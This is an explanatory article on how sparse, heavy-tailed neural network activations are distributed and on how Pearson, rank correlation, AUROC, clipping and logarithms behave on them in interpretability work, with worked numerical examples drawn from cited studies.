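# Statistics for sparse, heavy-tailed neural activations in interpretability research

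## How neural activations are distributed

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes between input and output. There are too many of these numbers to read one by one, so researchers summarise them with averages, correlations, simple classifiers or percentages of variance explained. These summaries are easiest to trust when values cluster around a mean and extremes are rare, which is often not the case inside a language model. Some quantities are near zero on almost every input and large on a handful, and others are thousands of times larger than their neighbours. On such data, two reasonable statistics can support opposite conclusions, for instance about whether two neurons respond to the same text. Neither statistic is safer in general, because an extreme value can be a nuisance or the only interesting thing in the data. Telling which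 requires some knowledge of how the values are distributed.

### Units, the residual stream and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, a large number that an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

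Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and contains the neurons. In the older and simpler design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result, which is called the pre-activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero.

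*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any scalar function of the network's input. A unit can be a neuron, one dimension of the residual stream, the output of a linear probe (a linear classifier trained to read some property off the vectors) or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A unit's activation is its value on one token.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to describe the same vectors in terms that are easier to interpret. The SAE converts a vector x into a much longer list of numbers, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a non-linear function, and then reconstructs the vector as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while a sparsity constraint keeps all but a few entries of f at zero. Each entry of f has its own direction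 in the original space, and an SAE feature is that direction together with its activation on each token. SAE features are therefore sparse by design, but whether neurons and residual-stream dimensions are sparse has to be measured.

### Sparsity, skew, kurtosis and bimodality

Take a unit that is 0 on 99 tokens and 10 on the hundredth. Its firing rate, the fraction of tokens on which it exceeds some threshold, is 1%. Its sparsity, the fraction of values at or near zero, is 99%. (Usage varies. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the name "activation sparsity" to the fraction of activations above zero, so a sparser neuron gets a lower score.)

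The hard part of measuring sparsity is choosing the threshold below which an activation counts as inactive. ReLU-type functions output exact zeros, so the threshold can be zero. *BitSparse* (2026) counts these zeros in the feed-forward layers of two models that use a squared ReLU. They make up 92.7% of values in Nemotron-H-8B and 82% in a small GPT with 162 million parameters, up from about half at the start of training. These figures are averages over both neurons and tokens, so a layer in which every neuron fires on 7% of tokens would have the same sparsity as one in which 7% of neurons fire on every token and the rest never fire.

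Most current models use smoother activation functions, SiLU or GELU, which produce many values near zero but no exact zeros. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how many activations can be removed from Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models without much loss of performance. It keeps only the largest entries of a vector, enough to make up a set fraction of its total absolute value, zeroes the rest, and reports the highest sparsity at which a model retains 99% of its performance. This is a sensible measure of redundancy, but it doesn't give a firing rate for a single unit, which still depends on the threshold chosen.

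Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average of (X − μ)³ divided by σ³, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail lies to the right. Kurtosis is the average of (X − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. In the example above, the one active token lies 9.95 standard deviations from the mean. The fourth power of that is about 9,801, and dividing by the 100 tokens gives a kurtosis of about 98, of which the other 99 tokens together contribute about 0.0001. Skewness is 9.85, again almost entirely from one token. Some papers, including *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), subtract 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero, and call the result excess kurtosis, so the same distribution can have a reported value of 4 in one paper and 1 in another.

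Distributions with different shapes can have the same kurtosis. A unit with only two values, off and on, has a kurtosis of 1 if it is on half the time and 98 if it is on 1% of the time. If it is on about 21% of the time, its kurtosis is 3, the same as a normal distribution's, but its skewness is 1.41 rather than 0.

A distribution has heavy tails when extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution of the same variance. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and decays exponentially on both sides, is a mild case with a kurtosis of 6. A unit with Laplace-distributed activations is more than five standard deviations from its mean about once in 1,200 tokens, compared with about once in 1.7 million for a normally distributed unit.

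The histogram of a bimodal distribution has two peaks. Suppose 10,000 activations fall into four bins, from low to high, with counts of 9,000, 700, 200 and 100. The counts only decrease, so the histogram has one peak with a tail, and any threshold between "off" and "on" is arbitrary. If the counts were 9,000, 100, 200 and 700, the histogram would have a second peak, and the dip before it would be a natural place for a threshold.

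### Heavy tails across tokens and within a vector

The activations of one layer can be arranged in a grid with a row for each token and a column for each unit. People use "heavy-tailed" to describe the distribution of values within a column or within a row, and these two properties are largely unrelated.

A heavy-tailed column is a unit that activates weakly on most tokens and strongly on a few. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example from an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty. The unit responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", and 99% of its 128,000 sampled activations were smaller than 0.00002 in magnitude. The rare large values are the unit's response to these pronouns, so an analysis that discards or shrinks them removes or weakens the signal.

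In a heavy-tailed row, a few dimensions of one token's vector are far larger than all the others. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found an early and extreme case in the language model XLNet. One dimension of its final layer had a mean activation of 180.0, while the other 767 averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Squaring these typical values gives 32,400 for the one dimension and about 460 for the rest combined, so that dimension accounts for nearly 99% of the vector's squared length.

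A dimension that stayed close to 180 on every token would have an ordinary distribution over tokens. The two kinds of tail can also coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose a dimension reads 400 on the first token of a 1,000-token text and has ordinary values, with a standard deviation of 1, on the rest. Its kurtosis over tokens is about 986. A neuron that fires on one rare word, once in 1,000 tokens, has a kurtosis of about 998. High kurtosis alone can't distinguish a selective detector from a spike that marks the start of the text, so a researcher has to check which tokens have the extreme values.

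### How common quiet units are

The best-known measurement of single neurons was made on GPT-2, now an old model. Gurnee and colleagues compared copies trained from different random seeds and selected the neurons whose activations correlate closely with those of some neuron in the other copies. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this criterion. Over 100 million tokens, their activations had very high skewness and kurtosis. The activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The remaining neurons usually had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3.

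So the typical GPT-2 neuron does not behave like a detector that stays silent on most inputs, at least before the activation function, where Gurnee and colleagues measured it. Two studies can correctly report different shapes for the same neuron if one measures before this function and the other after. For example, a normally distributed pre-activation with mean zero has a skewness of 1.6 and a kurtosis of 5.4 after a ReLU, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

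Later models show similar distributions, though the evidence is incomplete. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024), the histograms for Llama-3-8B all have a single peak centred on zero. They are close to normal for the vectors that enter the attention and feed-forward parts and closer to Laplace inside them. However, a few unusual units would hardly show in a histogram that pools a whole layer. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examined individual units in the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, using only inputs that share a label each time, such as news stories on one topic. Across five datasets, the mean skewness was within 0.007 of zero and the mean kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0.

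That is decent evidence that many units are not sparse, but it is weaker than it looks. Left-skewed and right-skewed units cancel out when skewness is averaged. Haider and colleagues also tested each unit against a normal curve, and nearly all passed, but the test tolerated a gap of up to 10% between the cumulative distributions. A unit that is normal except on 1% of inputs, where its activation is six standard deviations from the mean, would pass easily despite a kurtosis of 8.5. Restricting the data to one label also removes the contrast that would make a topic detector look bimodal. A unit's activations can be bell-shaped on sports news and on business news, but have two humps when the stories are mixed.

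Projections of the activation vectors onto random directions look even closer to normal. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an excess kurtosis below about 0.3 for most of its combinations of model and layer. The exceptions include a late layer of the protein model ESM3, at 1.11 (4.11 without the subtraction). A random direction mixes all the dimensions together, which pulls its distribution towards the normal, so one would least expect to find a rarely firing unit there.

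A strong activation can also be negative. In the gated feed-forward layers of current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be large with either sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) matches neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In the layer examined, each neuron had two matching features on average, one per sign. A rule that counts only activations above some positive threshold would miss half of such a neuron's behaviour.

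### Massive activations in recent models

Extreme values like those in XLNet still occur, and researchers now call them massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes them in Llama and Qwen models. They occur only in intermediate layers, in a few dimensions and at a few tokens, and the affected dimensions spike together in almost fixed proportions. One or two early blocks write the values into the residual stream, the blocks in between add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller, and one or a few late blocks cancel the values by writing their opposites. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward parts are counted separately, the spike appears at block 4 and disappears at block 62.

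The broadest survey of how large and how common massive activations are is *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which covers 24 open models from eight families, all run on the same 5,000 texts. It uses a criterion from earlier work, under which an activation is massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and also exceeds 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one massive activation. The table shows five of the models, with peak-to-median ratios calculated from the peaks and medians listed in the paper.

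| Model | Largest activation | Median in the same vector | Ratio | Meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,625 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | no |

Repeated subsamples of 1,000 texts gave peaks of the same order of magnitude in the four models checked, so the peaks are not due to a few unusual texts. Peaks vary enormously between model families, and parameter count predicts them poorly. The yes-or-no criterion is cruder than the underlying values. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails it despite a peak near 8,000 because its median is also high. Gemma 2 2B passes even though its listed peak is only 59 times the listed median, presumably because another token meets both conditions.

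Massive activations mostly don't seem to carry information about the text. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens, and the first token still produced a massive activation. They traced the cause to one dimension of the input to an early feed-forward block, which was 8.8 on that token while every other dimension stayed below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the block random numbers, the spike returned if the largest number was in that dimension, but not if it was in either of two others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input. Such a constant may well be useful to the model, but it is a nuisance for a researcher studying what the text means,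 because it is large enough to dominate the cosine similarity of two vectors or the squared error of an SAE.

### What "bimodal" refers to

Interpretability papers use "bimodal" of three different things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Calling a unit's values bimodal implies an off state and an on state with a dip between them. There is good evidence that some units are skewed and heavy-tailed, but little evidence of a second peak. The pronoun unit has one enormous peak and a tail, and most of the neurons and residual-stream dimensions measured so far appear to have a single peak.

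When firing rates across the features of an SAE are bimodal, the features fall into a rare group and an ordinary group. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an early SAE with 16,384 features for the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the other 40% formed a separate cluster at higher rates. Nearly all the rare features had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. One commenter suggested that they were on their way to never firing at all, although in that run they became more frequent late in training, and a second run with a different seed arrived at the same direction. The 60% figure does not generalise. The Anthropic SAE that the post set out to replicate had 7% of its features in the rare group, and a later run on a two-layer model had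 few. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic test bed for SAEs, by default makes firing rates follow a power law, which declines smoothly with no second peak. This is an assumption based on the frequencies of concepts in natural data.

Some SAE features fire often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, which they defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of these features from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had hardly any dense features, which suggests that they reflect something dense in the residual stream itself rather than an accident of training.

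The remaining use concerns similarity between dictionaries, the sets of features that different SAEs learn. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* takes each feature of a 1,024-feature SAE and finds its highest cosine similarity with any feature of an 8,192-feature SAE. The scores peak near 0.3 and near 1. Random vectors reproduce the lower peak almost exactly, so the split is between features that both SAEs learned and features with no counterpart in the larger one. The result is convincing for the tiny transformer tested, whose feed-forward layers have 128 neurons. It doesn't show how often a feature fires or how its activations are distributed.

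### Precision and recall

Once a researcher chooses a threshold, a unit either fires on a token or does not, so four counts describe its relation to a concept. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, 100 of which contain the concept. The unit fires on 100 tokens, and 80 of those contain the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unit silent | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
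| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the fraction of the unit's firings that occur on the concept, and recall is the fraction of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires. Both are 80 out of 100, or 0.8.

Precision and recall here measure how well the unit detects the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure how well the concept predicts when the unit fires, so their "recall" is precision as defined above, and their "precision" is recall. The swap isn't noticeable with the counts in the table, but it is in one of their examples, where a unit fires only on the three pets in a set of six animal pictures. For the concept "animal", the unit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 by the definitions above, but Oikarinen and colleagues report a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

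## Pearson and rank correlation between two units

A correlation coefficient uses every activation and, unlike precision and recall, needs no threshold. This helps because most units have no natural threshold. It also compares two units directly, without a labelled concept, so researchers can use it to look for a neuron's counterpart in another model.

### Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and AUROC

Pearson's r multiplies the two units' deviations from their means on each token, adds up the products, and scales the total to lie between −1 and 1:

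r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

If both units are 100 times further from their means on one token than on another, the first token contributes 10,000 times as much to the numerator of the Pearson correlation.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r applied to ranks. The lowest activation has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Tied values each get the mean of the ranks they occupy, so if the two lowest values are equal, both get rank 1.5 (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016, *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*).

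Kendall's τ is computed from pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if the same token has the higher activation for both units, and discordant if the two units rank the tokens in opposite orders. τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. A pair tied on either unit adds nothing to the numerator. τ-b, a common variant for data with ties, divides instead by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs not tied on the first and second unit.

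AUROC applies when one of the two variables is yes-or-no, such as the presence of a concept. It is the probability that a random token with the concept has a higher activation than a random token without it, with ties counted as half.

These measures can disagree even on five tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Unit B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 40 |
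| Rank in A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank in B | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |

Pearson's r is 0.999, Spearman's ρ is 0.76 and Kendall's τ is 0.60 (τ-b is 0.67). The fifth token accounts for nearly all of r. If a concept is present on tokens 2 and 5, unit A's AUROC for it is 3.5/6, or 0.58, because its activation on token 5 is higher than on all three concept-free tokens, while its activation on token 2 equals one of them and is lower than the other two.

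Changing the 50 to 5 million would not change either rank correlation or the AUROC. According to *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), Kendall usually has a smaller error than Spearman when bursts of extreme noise contaminate normally distributed data. On sparse units, though, the two have the same strengths and weaknesses.

### What Pearson's r assumes

Pearson's r is a valid measure of linear association whenever both variables have finite, non-zero variance, even if they are not normally distributed. Its square is the share of one unit's variance that the best straight-line prediction from the other unit accounts for.

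The textbook significance tests and confidence intervals rely on normality, and switching to ranks does not remove the problem. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) calls it a misconception that tests of Spearman's ρ that assume joint normality still work on non-normal data. Heavy tails also make r less precise, because its variance depends on fourth moments, but they don't make it the wrong quantity to estimate.

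*Adjust Pearson's r to Measure Arbitrary Monotone Dependence* (2022) points out that r also reflects increasing relationships that aren't linear, but understates them. The understatement can be severe when tails are heavy. If x is standard normal, r is 0.76 for y = eˣ and only 0.27 for y = e²ˣ, although y is an increasing function of x in both cases and Spearman's ρ is 1. Two units could therefore have a low r even if they detect the same thing, when one responds in proportion to its strength and the other much more steeply.

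### One extreme token

Suppose two units are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, on 9,999 tokens, and both equal 1,000 on one more token. That extreme token adds 1,000,000 to the sum of products, while the other tokens add 0, give or take 100. Each unit's sum of squares is 1,000,000 from the extreme token plus about 10,000 from the rest. The Pearson correlation r is therefore about 1,000,000 / 1,010,000, or 0.99.

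The extreme token has rank 10,000 for both units. It adds 0.0003 to Spearman's ρ, which stays at about 0, within the usual sampling noise of 0.01. If both units take the value M on one of n tokens, Pearson's r is approximately M² / (n + M²). With n = 10,000, a value of 100 is enough to bring r to 0.5, while a value of 10 brings it only to 0.01.

De Winter and colleagues show a milder version by simulation. They drew 200 points from a weakly correlated normal distribution, with r = 0.231 and ρ = 0.222 in the sample, then added one more point, trying every position on a grid from −5 to 5. Across these positions, r ranged from 0.100 to 0.312, but ρ only from 0.204 to 0.233. They recommend Spearman for heavy-tailed variables and for data with outliers. This is sensible for questionnaires, where an extreme answer is often a mistake, but the advice holds only if the extreme value is not what the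 researcher is looking for.

Massive activations fit that presumption fairly well. Unlike a stray outlier, though, they are not diluted by more data. If two dimensions both reach 400 on the first token of every 1,000-token text and are otherwise independent with variance 1, r is 0.99 for one text and still 0.99 for a million, because each new text adds another first token.

How much this matters in practice depends on the tokens in the sample. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE dictionary for four language models from different families. As a baseline, they matched raw residual-stream dimensions across the models, pairing each with the one it correlated with best. The median absolute r was 0.14, and it did not change when they left out the dimensions with massive activations. This supports their baseline, but it is weak evidence that such dimensions are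 harmless in general. None of their token positions had a vector more than eight times the median size, so the sample probably contained no spikes.

### A perfect detector of a rare concept

Suppose a concept is present on 1% of tokens, and a unit has its highest activations on exactly those tokens. On the other 99%, the unit's activations are continuous noise. Its AUROC is 1, the maximum, but Spearman's ρ between the unit and the concept is only 0.17.

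To see why, let p be the fraction of tokens with the concept and A the unit's AUROC. Let U be each token's rank divided by the number of tokens. U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Let Y be 1 on tokens with the concept and 0 on the rest, so its variance is p(1−p). The ranks of a two-valued variable also take two values, so ρ is the Pearson correlation between U and Y.

A token with the concept outranks, on average, a fraction A of the concept-free tokens and half of the other concept tokens. Its mean U is therefore (1−p)A + p/2. By the same reasoning, the mean U of a concept-free token is p(1−A) + (1−p)/2. The difference between the two simplifies to A − ½. The covariance of any variable with a yes-or-no variable is p(1−p) times the difference in means, so

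ρ = p(1−p)(A − ½) / √(p(1−p)/12) = √(3p(1−p)) · (2·AUROC − 1).

With p = 0.01 and an AUROC of 1, ρ is √0.0297, or 0.17. The maximum ρ is 0.87 for a concept present on half of all tokens, 0.52 for one on 10% and 0.05 for one on 0.1%. Comparing ρ across concepts can therefore be misleading. A unit with an AUROC of 0.6 for a concept on half of all tokens also has a ρ of 0.17, the same as the perfect detector of the 1% concept. Kendall's τ for that perfect detector is even lower, at 0.02, or 0.14 for τ-b.

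In *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025) explain that this ceiling applies beyond Spearman's formula, because no symmetric measure can equal 1 whenever one variable is a perfect increasing predictor of the other. A symmetric measure has to count prediction in both directions, and although the unit's activation determines whether the concept is present, the concept's absence does not determine how a token ranks among the 99% that are noise. Walz et al. instead use an asymmetric measure, which divides the covariance of the two sets of ranks by the variance of the outcome's ranks alone, and prove that it equals 2·AUROC − 1 for a yes-or-no outcome. Somers' D, an older measure that corrects Kendall's τ in the corresponding way, gives the same number.

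Pearson's r depends on how strongly the unit fires. If the noise is standard normal and the activation is 10 on every token with the concept, r is 0.71, and if the activation is 100, r is 0.995. If the unit's activations are instead normally distributed across all tokens and the concept tokens are the top 1%, r is 0.27. This sensitivity to magnitude was a drawback in the last example, but here it distinguishes a unit with a clear response from one whose top values barely stand out.

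AUROC does not reflect that difference, and it can also mislead when concepts are rare. With 100 concept tokens among 10,000, an AUROC of 0.99 means that an average of 99 concept-free tokens outrank each concept token. AUROC is a good measure of how well a unit ranks tokens, but a poor guide to how often a high activation means the concept is present.

### Ties at zero

The value of 0.17 assumes that the unit's low activations all differ. An SAE feature, or a neuron after a ReLU, is instead exactly 0 on most tokens, and all these tokens share one rank. If a fraction z of the activations are exactly 0, the variance of the scaled ranks falls from 1/12 to (1 − z³)/12, and the formula becomes

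ρ = √(3p(1−p) / (1 − z³)) · (2·AUROC − 1).

For a perfect detector of a concept on 1% of tokens, the result depends heavily on z:

| Fraction of tokens at exactly 0 | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 98% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 1.00 |

Ties help only if they cover nearly all the tokens without the concept. In the last row, adding random noise of size one millionth to each activation would cut ρ from 1.00 to 0.17, while r and AUROC would barely change. Rounding tiny values to zero would have the opposite effect. So using rank correlation still involves choosing a threshold for "inactive", because it requires deciding which values to treat as equal. A Spearman comparison between SAE features and GELU neurons therefore partly reflects how many exact zeros each has.

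When both variables have only two values, Spearman's correlation equals Pearson's r. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) works out Spearman's formula for this case and gets the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's r for binary variables.

Statisticians treat ties in different ways. In *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use a version of ρ that keeps the scaling for continuous data even when many values are zero. Its maximum is 1 − z³, where z is the larger of the two variables' fractions of zeros. Two identical units that are zero on 99% of tokens would have a ρ of 0.03, whereas Spearman with mean ranks gives 1. Arends and colleagues therefore advise judging a value against the range it could have reached. A related paper, *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025), warns that the usual ways of breaking ties can perform poorly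 when there are many ties.

Breaking ties by token order can make unrelated units look strongly correlated. A common shortcut for computing ranks is to apply argsort twice, which gives every token its own rank. If the sort leaves equal values in their original order, the zeros of both units are ranked in the order of the text. Two independent units that each fire on 1% of tokens then have a ρ of about 0.96.

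### Matching neurons across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues used Pearson's r to search for the same neurons in separately trained copies of GPT-2. They took each neuron in one copy and found its highest correlation with any neuron in another. This maximum can be high by chance, because there are tens of thousands of candidates, or because both neurons follow some broad property of the text. For a baseline, they multiplied the activations of each layer in the other copy by a random matrix, so that every "neuron" became a random mixture of the real ones, and found the highest correlation again. The difference between the two maxima, averaged over four other copies, is the neuron's excess correlation. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeded 0.5.

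By this criterion, about 1.3% of neurons were universal in the medium-sized GPT-2, a similar share in Pythia-160M, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. A universal neuron's best correlation varied little between copies of the model, with an average gap of only 0.105 between the copy where it was highest and the copy where it was lowest.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of the small model through training, using the same measure on 5 million tokens rather than 100 million. The percentages of universal neurons depended far more on the threshold than on the stage of training:

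| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and over 90% in the last two layers. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately instead of to an average over four.

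They also set neurons' outputs to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, whereas zeroing "all non-universal neurons" barely changed them. The second result is hard to believe if some 95% of the feed-forward neurons were zeroed. The paper also describes the non-universal neurons as controls, so perhaps the comparison used a smaller sample. Either way, the results suggest that a high Pearson correlation identifies neurons that have a large effect on the model's predictions.

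Would a rank measure have picked the same ones? Suppose that two neurons fire on exactly the same fraction p of tokens, and that these are the highest activations of both. Spearman's ρ then splits into three parts:

ρ = (1−p)³ · ρ_quiet + 3p(1−p) + p³ · ρ_firing

Here ρ_quiet is the rank correlation among the tokens on which neither neuron fires, and ρ_firing is the rank correlation among those on which both do. With p = 0.01, ρ_quiet has a weight of 0.970, ρ_firing has a weight of one millionth, and perfect agreement on when to fire adds 0.03. Two neurons that perfectly detect the same rare concept but have independent background noise would therefore have a ρ of 0.03. Their r would be 0.5 if they fire at 10 standard deviations of the noise, and 0.8 at 20.

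A result from Walz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For two continuous variables, (ρ + 1)/2 is a weighted average of AUROCs, one for each threshold that could split the second variable into a yes-or-no outcome. The weights are largest at the median and shrink towards the extremes. Thresholds in the top 1%, which matter most for a rarely firing neuron, together get 0.03% of the weight.

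A rank correlation of 0.5 would therefore have required the two neurons' quiet activations to agree, with a ρ_quiet of about 0.48. They might agree, since both models read the same text. But GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which maps all negative inputs to values between −0.17 and 0 and doesn't always preserve their order. An input of −4 becomes −0.0001 and an input of −1 becomes −0.16, so the token with the more negative input gets the higher rank. The universal neurons' inputs are usually negative, so these small differences would determine most of the ranking. Spearman correlation would probably have identified a different set of neurons, with fewer selective detectors and more neurons that vary gently with the text.

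Pearson correlation suits a search for neurons that detect the same thing, but it also affects which neurons count as universal. A few large coincident spikes are enough to produce a high r, and the random mixtures in the baseline dilute each neuron's spikes among thousands of others. Both effects raise the excess correlation of sparse neurons, which makes the high skewness and kurtosis of universal neurons less surprising. The finding that few neurons are universal applies to universality as measured by this excess correlation.

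Pearson was also more practical because it needs only running sums, so Gurnee and colleagues never had to store the activations, while exact ranks require all the values at once. They estimated that storage would take 36 petabytes, but two bytes for each of 98,304 neurons in two models over 100 million tokens comes to about 39 terabytes. One could also avoid storing the activations by estimating each neuron's distribution from a sample and correlating approximate ranks as the tokens are processed.

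Pearson remains in use for SAE features. Ognev and colleagues used it to correlate the activations of each shared feature across their four models, and the ranking of SharedSAE and a competing method, SPARC, reversed depending on how the active features were chosen. When the models chose them by a joint vote, a feature fired in all four at once by construction, and SPARC had a median correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for SharedSAE. When each model chose its own active features, the median fell to 0.00 for SPARC but only to 0.79 for SharedSAE.

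### Studies in which the measures agreed

Two studies of image models checked whether their conclusions depended on the measure and found that they did not.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a network similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier, and matched their units by Pearson correlation. Many first-layer units had near-perfect counterparts in another copy, but 17% had no match above 0.5, and in the fourth layer 92% had none. They then repeated the matching with mutual information, which can detect relationships that Pearson correlation misses, and called the results qualitatively the same. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were unchanged.

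This is close to a test of Pearson against ranks. To estimate mutual information, Li and colleagues sorted each unit's activations into bins that each held 5% of the values, with an extra bin for values near zero. Outside that extra bin, only the order of the values mattered. But the test was easy, because the best pairs in the first layer had correlations near 1, where any reasonable measure would agree. With 5% bins, a unit that fires on 1% of inputs would have background values in its top bin too, unless those values were at zero.

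Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If such an image for the "cat" unit shows what the network responds to in real cats, it should activate similar units in earlier layers to those that photographs of cats activate. To test this, they correlated the activations that two images produced across all the units in a layer of an image classifier. Through the first two thirds of the network, photographs were about as dissimilar to visualisations of their own class as to photographs of other classes.

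They used Spearman, arguing that it is the correct measure because they wanted to know whether the same units respond, not whether the relationship is linear. They also plotted Pearson and cosine similarity and reached the same conclusion. All the main plots use a relative scale, where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If one measure gives consistently lower values than another, this scale removes the difference, which may explain part of the agreement. This suggests that the low ceiling of rank correlation matters when using a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 or comparing concepts of different frequency, but not when comparing scores that all have the same ceiling.

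### Clipping, logarithms and active tokens

Clipping and taking logarithms are two options between using the raw values and replacing them with ranks. Clipping sets every value beyond some limit to that limit. A logarithm compresses large values gradually. If the data has both positive and negative values, one can take log(1 + |x|) and then restore the sign.

The table shows the results of applying both to the earlier examples, with clipping at ±5. The background is standard normal noise in every example, and the detectors activate at 10 on the 1% of tokens with the concept. The figures exclude sampling noise.

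| | Pearson | Clipped | Logarithm | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent units, one shared token at 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Perfect detector and its concept | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Two perfect detectors of the same concept | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Both remedies remove the nuisance almost as well as Spearman and keep more of the signal, but they still lose a good deal of it. Clipping discards how far a value lies beyond the limit, so activations of 6 and 600 become the same. Some people clip at a percentile, but if a unit is zero on all but 0.5% of tokens, its 99th percentile is zero. Clipping there would make the unit constant, and its correlation with any other unit would be undefined.

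A logarithm preserves the order of the values but greatly shrinks the distances between large ones. A plain logarithm of positive activations also makes the step from 0.001 to 0.01 as large as the step from 1 to 10, so it amplifies small differences that may be meaningless.

Restricting the correlation to tokens where both units are active discards the most information. Suppose two features each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens and coincide on 20. On those 20 tokens alone, r can be as high as 1, even though 80% of each feature's firings occur without the other. If the zeros are included and each feature has a constant activation when it fires, r is 0.19. Ognev and colleagues kept the zeros because dropping them would hide real disagreements, where a feature fires in one model but not in another. Rank correlation over the jointly active tokens is still useful for measuring whether two units agree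 on strength when both fire. Arends and colleagues calculate it as one component of an overall ρ that also accounts for the zeros.

Keeping only the tokens on which at least one feature fires biases the correlation downward. Suppose two independent features each fire on 1% of tokens. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, at least one feature fires on about 199, and both fire on only about one. Among those 199 tokens, one feature is nearly always silent when the other fires, so r is about −0.99.

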